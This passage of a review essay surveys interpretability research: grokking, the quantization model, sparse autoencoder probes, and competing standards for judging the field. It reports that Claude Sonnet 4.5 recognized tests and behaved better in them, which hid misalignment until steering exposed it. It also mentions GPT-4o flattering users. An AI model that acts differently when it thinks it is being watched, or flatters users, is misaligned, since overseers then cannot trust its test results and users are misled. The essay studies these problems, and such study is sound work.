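| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly falls | The network loses its memorized answers |

The last stage depends on weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. The circular algorithm needs smaller parameters than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. The network had thus been learning the algorithm for thousands of passes before its test scores improved.

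Here, studying the mechanism revealed gradual progress that the ordinary curves did not show. But the researchers could calculate the two measures only after finding the five patterns in the finished network. They say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracked progress well for addition and a different one worked for multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits even on addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how circular patterns arise from random starting values in a two-layer network, and uses it to explain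 the stages of grokking.

### The quantization model

If abilities arrive suddenly, we need to explain why the average loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. In their model, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often each is needed to predict text follows a power law.

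Suppose the kth most common skill is needed in a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1). An example has loss b before the network learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, its average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the share of examples that need a skill it still lacks. That share is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the average loss approaches a as a power law in n.

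With α = 1, a network that has learned 10 skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8 per cent of examples. This share falls to 3.0 per cent with 20 skills and 1.5 per cent with 40. Learning the 21st skill completely changes the network's performance on the examples that need it, but those examples are only 0.14 per cent of the total, so the average hardly changes.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual tasks quite suddenly as the amount of data or the size of the network increased, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that sudden learning of individual tasks can produce a scaling law, though the researchers designed the data to have the required structure.

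The results on real text were less clear. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting most tokens requires several skills. This is plausible, but it makes their theoretical model harder to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve.

Other theories also allow for both smooth averages and sudden gains. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work in which several skills improve smoothly but an ability that combines them appears suddenly, because the skills' success rates multiply, as in the ten-token example. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from the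 barriers that training must overcome, without assuming that how often each skill is needed in text also follows one.

Several observations would help to distinguish these accounts:

- **Intermediate levels of a single skill.** Researchers could measure one skill on a continuous scale, over many seeds and closely spaced points in training. The quantization model predicts two levels with little between them, while gradual learning predicts many intermediate values. The split between runs found by Zhao and colleagues favours distinct levels, but only for a few tasks.
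- **The parts of a combined ability.** If the quantization model is right, the component skills should themselves appear suddenly. If the jump comes from multiplication, they should improve smoothly when tested separately.
- **The order of learning.** The model predicts that a common skill comes before an equally useful but rarer one in every well-trained run. If the order often varied with the seed, that part of the model would be wrong. The varying order in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task is not a fair test, because the network needed all the outputs equally often.
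- **A change in the frequencies.** Training on text in which the frequencies of skills no longer follow a power law should change the shape of the loss curve. If barriers produce the power law, it could survive.

The model also predicts how two measured exponents are related. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters and the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each one, the data exponent should equal the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent. With the constants that Hoffmann's team first published for Chinchilla, the predicted data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, and the measured one is 0.28. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, the prediction is 0.26 and the measured value is 0.37. The corrected figures therefore count against at least this simple version of the model, although the prediction could change if skills need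 different numbers of parameters.

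## How interpretability research is judged

Nanda and colleagues worked out almost everything about how their small network does modular addition, a task that doesn't require a neural network. Whether such a study is a success depends on the standard used to judge it. Neel Nanda went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete explanations of networks and would measure progress by what its methods could do. Other researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether an experiment could prove it wrong, or by whether its authors ran the usual checks.

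### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team wants to make future AI systems safe, but it can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so it uses proxy tasks. Suppose the goal is to keep a future model from detecting that it is being tested, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. A researcher can try to suppress that awareness in a current model and measure the result. The proxy task is good if success would make the researcher more confident of reaching the goal.

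The team also wants comparisons with simple baselines. It recommends starting with the easiest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe, which classifies activations by a weighted sum of their values. More complicated methods have to do better than these.

The task can also be a prediction, for example that switching off a certain feature will change a certain answer, so research aimed at understanding a network can meet the standard. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda warns that researchers easily fool themselves and that even true findings can be useless, so the task should track something that matters.

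### What the autoencoder scores measured

The team made the change partly because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent most of 2024 working on. At first it judged them by the same two measurements on which Anthropic's tanh-penalty autoencoders had looked good: sparsity (how few features are active at once) and reconstruction (how well the autoencoder's output can replace the real activations).

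Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.50. Replacing its activations with an old autoencoder's output raises the loss to 2.60, while a new autoencoder's output raises it to 2.55. Both autoencoders use 50 features at a time, so the new one has halved the increase in loss without using more features. But nobody knows how small the increase must be before the features are a reliable guide to the model, and nobody expects it to reach zero. Researchers also can't tell from these scores what the new autoencoder can do that the old one couldn't. "I honestly don't think I learned that much," Nanda says of the first half of 2024.

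In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with better scores also gave better results on a practical task, training probes to classify text. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they note that newer designs had improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, and warn that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

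Average interpretability scores can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team explained in March 2025. Suppose a hypothetical autoencoder has 100,000 features. Of these, 98,000 each respond to one particular pair of words and are easy to interpret, but each is active on only one token in 100,000. The other 2,000 are uninterpretable, and each is active on 5 per cent of tokens. If an interpretable feature scores 1 and an uninterpretable one 0, the average is 0.98. On a typical token, however, about 100 uninterpretable features are active and only one interpretable feature is. Weighting each feature by how often it is active reduces the average to about 0.01.

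Smith and colleagues then changed the training penalty to discourage features that activate very often. This removed most of these features, and the weighted interpretability score stayed the same or improved. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same sparsity, so the results were worse by the old measurements.

### Autoencoder probes against baselines

Smith and colleagues wanted a task on which SAEs ought to have an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They reasoned that a probe using a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one using all the activations, and would therefore be more accurate on unfamiliar requests.

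They trained their probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

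The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than the original linear probe's on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the researchers had used them to help clean the data. One of the best SAE features for telling harmful training prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such accidental differences before training the final probes. Without that step, the linear probe might have relied on them.

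Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the list. This shows whether SAEs would help someone who already has the standard methods. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when there were very few examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when many labels were wrong.

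The feature-based probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", scored an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French.

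The results also depended heavily on how much effort Kantamneni and colleagues put into the baselines. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues' first SAE probes looked only at the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Using the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the share fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the baseline a way to use the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to do better.

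Kantamneni and colleagues cite one exception, a study in which, when labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider such cases rather niche.

These results are good evidence against using current SAEs to detect a concept that people can already label, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the features a model uses. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe at this task, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. They gave SAE research a lower priority but still recommend SAEs when researchers don't know what they are looking for, as in the game where teams searched a model for a hidden objective.

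### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's leading example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The measured rate unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The new model was much better than earlier ones at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one.

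Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which means shifting a model's activations by a fixed set of numbers while the model runs. As Nanda describes it, the team recorded activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference between them from the model's activations during the tests. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

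The 0 per cent figure was a correct average of how the model behaved in the tests. Using it to estimate how the model behaves elsewhere would have been a mistake of construct validity. Ten times as many tests would have narrowed the margin of error around zero and made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

The 8 per cent isn't the true rate either, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The numbers that the team subtracted might also represent something besides that awareness, such as a tendency to behave well, whose removal could cause misbehaviour that the model would never normally show. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts it. The natural control is to subtract other sets of numbers of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the 0 per cent was unreliable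 than that the 8 per cent is right.

Lindsey's team did not need to know how the model recognizes a test. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the simple subtraction, although many researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for such concepts. The example fits DeepMind's preference for simple methods, and it supports working with a network's internals more than explaining them.

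### Objections to proxy tasks

A proxy task can stop tracking its goal, especially once people optimize for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly says it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss more careful deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell them how to recognize that the two have already diverged. The perfect score in the Sonnet case aroused suspicion, but a score of 3 per cent might not have.

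Some critics think the approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a network's internals, but when only the score counts, they may lose to someone who just changes the prompt. Work that teaches people something without improving a score then gets dropped. The team answers that a prediction about the network can serve as the task. This protects explanations precise enough to yield predictions, but an interesting observation that nobody can explain yet could still be dropped.

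A related objection is that important discoveries rarely start from a task. Newton could hardly have listed the uses of mechanics before working it out. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove practical. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be right, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. The team believes the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. Its compromise is to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that confirms the finding.

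Lindsey and the Anthropic team instead pick an interesting question or a strange behaviour and investigate it with features, probes and steering until someone understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The best example of proxy-task research therefore came from people who do not use proxy tasks to guide their work. The DeepMind team thinks the Anthropic team succeeded because it had good judgement and chose important problems that few others had studied, and doubts that most researchers could do the same. That may be true of a five-person team inside a leading AI company, but nobody has compared the two ways of working.

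### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Isabelle Lee and colleagues set a different standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026). They argue that interpretability could serve as a way of evaluating models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims met three conditions:

- **Falsifiable.** Engineers need claims that a test could refute if they are to find and repair the cause of a known fault.
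- **Reproducible.** Researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis, including on unfamiliar kinds of input. Otherwise an apparent flaw in the model's reasoning may be noise.
- **Predictive.** The claim implies how the model will behave in conditions that nobody has tried, so that people can look for failures before they happen.

Their main example is a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training text all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form could be responding to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the system is biased. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse can settle the question because the two explanations predict different activations for it, which they never do for text like the training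 text.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models and attention maps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. An expert can therefore correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. Attention maps show how strongly a model attends to each part of its input.

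| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four methods meets all three conditions. The researchers assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without a scoring procedure. SAEs are rated "no" on reproducibility, which is consistent with evidence that autoencoders trained with different seeds share only a minority of their features, although the regions of activation space they describe are more stable. Probes are rated "yes", but this supports them less than it seems to, since probes can also consistently read sentiment from random networks.

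A whole family of methods is also hard to rate, because whether a method provides adequate evidence depends on the claim. For example, a probe alone can test whether a network's activations contain information about negation, but not whether the network uses that information.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They also set a stricter test of faithfulness, in which the steps of an explanation must match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. An explanation based on a lookup table would reproduce every output and still be wrong about how the network works. That error matters for predicting the effect of an edit to the network's weights, though not for getting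 the right sums.

### Audits and open review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how outsiders can tell whether a research team did its work properly. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

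Their June 2026 proposal lists common mistakes and a check for each. The examples in the last column come from other studies and the film-review case.

| Mistake | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails on other data | Test it on altered inputs and on new kinds of data | Neuron 221, which seemed to be about songs |
| The authors chose favourable cases | Use random or complete samples and report failures | Six film reviews |
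| The authors skipped basic controls | Repeat the analysis on random networks or with scrambled labels | SAE features that score well on random networks |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Intervene on the part in question | A probe that reads information the network never uses |

They also want a website for continuous review, where researchers could post criticisms, failed replications and results too small for a paper. Such results are easy to miss at present. For example, Variengien's causal scrubbing of the indirect object circuit appeared in a comment on a forum post. Users would also debate and revise the guidelines there, and software would record which claims depend on which, so that refuting an assumption would cast doubt on every claim that relies on it.

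Lan and colleagues consider the objection that practical results are enough, so nobody needs a checklist if steering works. They reply that somebody has to define "works", and that the benchmark behind the definition may not represent real use. The 0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this well. They also warn that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is, so they want minimal guidelines that remain open to revision. The larger difficulty is practical, because the site depends on volunteer researchers and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered the users it needs.

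Orgad and colleagues offer a checklist for judging interpretability research by its usefulness. They call research actionable if it helps people make decisions about something other than interpretability. They say researchers should name a problem and an audience, propose a specific action, test it in realistic conditions, and show that it beats standard methods such as prompting. They give the example of robotics research that achieved leading results with a third of the original data by estimating how much each training example helped or harmed a robot's performance.

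A result can do well on one checklist and badly on the other. The account of addition on a circle held up under several interventions and does well on Lan and colleagues' list, but it does badly on Orgad and colleagues' list because no practical decision depends on it. Steering Sonnet 4.5 explained little about the mechanism, but it does well on Orgad and colleagues' list because it led to a better safety test.

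### How reviewers respond

There is little direct evidence about how conference reviewers treat interpretability papers. Orgad and colleagues say that papers can be accepted for the novelty of a method alone, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering", but they do not count how often either happens. Their one figure about reviewers comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine learning conference, where 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

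The figure depends on how many people review each paper. If each paper had three reviewers, and they made the complaint independently of one another, about 8 per cent of reviews would contain it, since 1 − 0.92³ is roughly 0.22. The workshop was also about this topic, so authors had reason to stress practical uses and reviewers had reason to look for them. The rate at the main conference could be higher or lower. The figure doesn't show whether such complaints lead to rejection, or how often reviewers ask for benchmark averages instead. Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers could count the different requests and compare them with the decisions.

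Citations give indirect evidence of influence. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that found other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for ideas and seldom as the reason for changing how they train, design or evaluate models.

### The case against the mechanistic programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that better standards would help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the attempt to explain models through their neurons and circuits has failed and that the field should put fewer resources into it.

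Some critics of mechanistic interpretability compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also argue from compression. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a vastly smaller model should be able to do the same job. They conclude that any explanation short enough to read must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

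This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out everything else the model has learned. The point about unusual cases still applies, because the indirect object circuit covers a single behaviour and matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning follows steps people could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The assumption held for the addition network, but that network is tiny.

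Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They cite saliency maps that hardly changed when the network's weights were random, a BERT neuron whose meaning varied with the dataset, and sparse autoencoders. They also describe a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. They conclude that the returns so far are "roughly nonexistent".

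The examples show a pattern of exciting results that later tests weakened. But they are all failures, so they can't show how often the research fails. The complaint that neurons respond to several unrelated things is also somewhat weaker since Cammarata and others re-examined neurons in 2026.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is very similar, so the most prominent practical success since their article supports their alternative. But their argument about compression also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for "honesty" is an even shorter summary than a circuit and could also miss unusual cases.

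### Potts's answers to sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford University is more hopeful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers six objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can explain such complex systems | People built these systems and can examine every part of them, and biologists have a harder job |
| Engineers need results, not analysis | In the long run engineers need theories, as structural engineers need models of wind |
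| Interpretability is only analysis | The best techniques can also improve models |
| It hasn't improved models | The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for models of another type |
| Simple methods win once developers scale them up | Analysis can help find methods that scale, such as better ways of encoding word positions |
| It hasn't made AI safer | Mostly conceded |

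The fourth reply depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal studies of how networks learn and behave, but Hendrycks and Hiscott do not criticize those studies. Induction heads are a better answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because they are a mechanism inside the network and their discovery influenced later designs.

On safety, Potts says that interpretability has "not really come close" to its goal and that there are no success stories. The example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users excessively in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or features to do this. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing to judge a model's risk today, while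 investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month, and one of its behavioural tests had stopped working in just this way. The steering experiment is therefore close to the success story that Potts lacked. Behavioural tests were still necessary, because researchers got the 8 per cent figure by measuring the model's behaviour while they altered its activations.

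### One feature under each standard

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seems to respond to ungrammatical text. They tested it on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, where its AUC was 0.76. When the feature marked a sentence labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, the sentence often did look wrong. The researchers therefore asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took a majority vote, which contradicted the dataset's label for 25 per cent of them.

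| Standard | Verdict on the feature |
|---|---|
| Beats baselines as a classifier | No |
| Helps people discover something unexpected | Yes, but a baseline found it too |
| Leads to a practical action | Yes, correcting the labels |
| Falsifiable | Yes |
| Reproducible | Unknown |
| Predictive | Partly |
| Passes an audit | Not yet |

As a classifier, the feature was about as accurate on the corrected labels as logistic regression. It did much better on the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the original labels for those sentences are wrong by definition and any classifier that follows them less closely will tend to score higher. If two classifiers have the same overall accuracy and one does better on the mislabelled sentences, it must do worse on the rest. Since a quarter of the sentences were mislabelled, a lead of 30 percentage points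 on them requires a deficit of 10 points on the others.

The feature led the researchers to the faulty labels. They later found that logistic regression picks out similar sentences. By DeepMind's standard, then, the SAE has no clear advantage, except that its features are easier to browse. Someone who only wants a cleaner dataset could use either method. Olah and Jermyn might consider the list of odd sentences a worthwhile observation even without a comparison.

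The scientific criteria apply to the claim that the feature tracks bad grammar. That claim is falsifiable, because the suspicious sentences could have turned out to be grammatical. It is partly predictive, because the disagreements pointed to errors before the vote confirmed them. However, the judges were language models, which may share the studied model's idea of grammar. They also rejected labels more often than human judges, who disagreed with the dataset 13 per cent of the time.

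The feature comes from an autoencoder with about a million features, and larger autoencoders tend to share fewer features across seeds, so it might not appear in another training run. The researchers also singled it out as an interesting case among 113 datasets, and their evidence is classification results without an intervention. Switching the feature off and checking whether the model still distinguishes good sentences from bad ones would help to show whether the model uses it, though the result wouldn't matter for correcting CoLA's labels.
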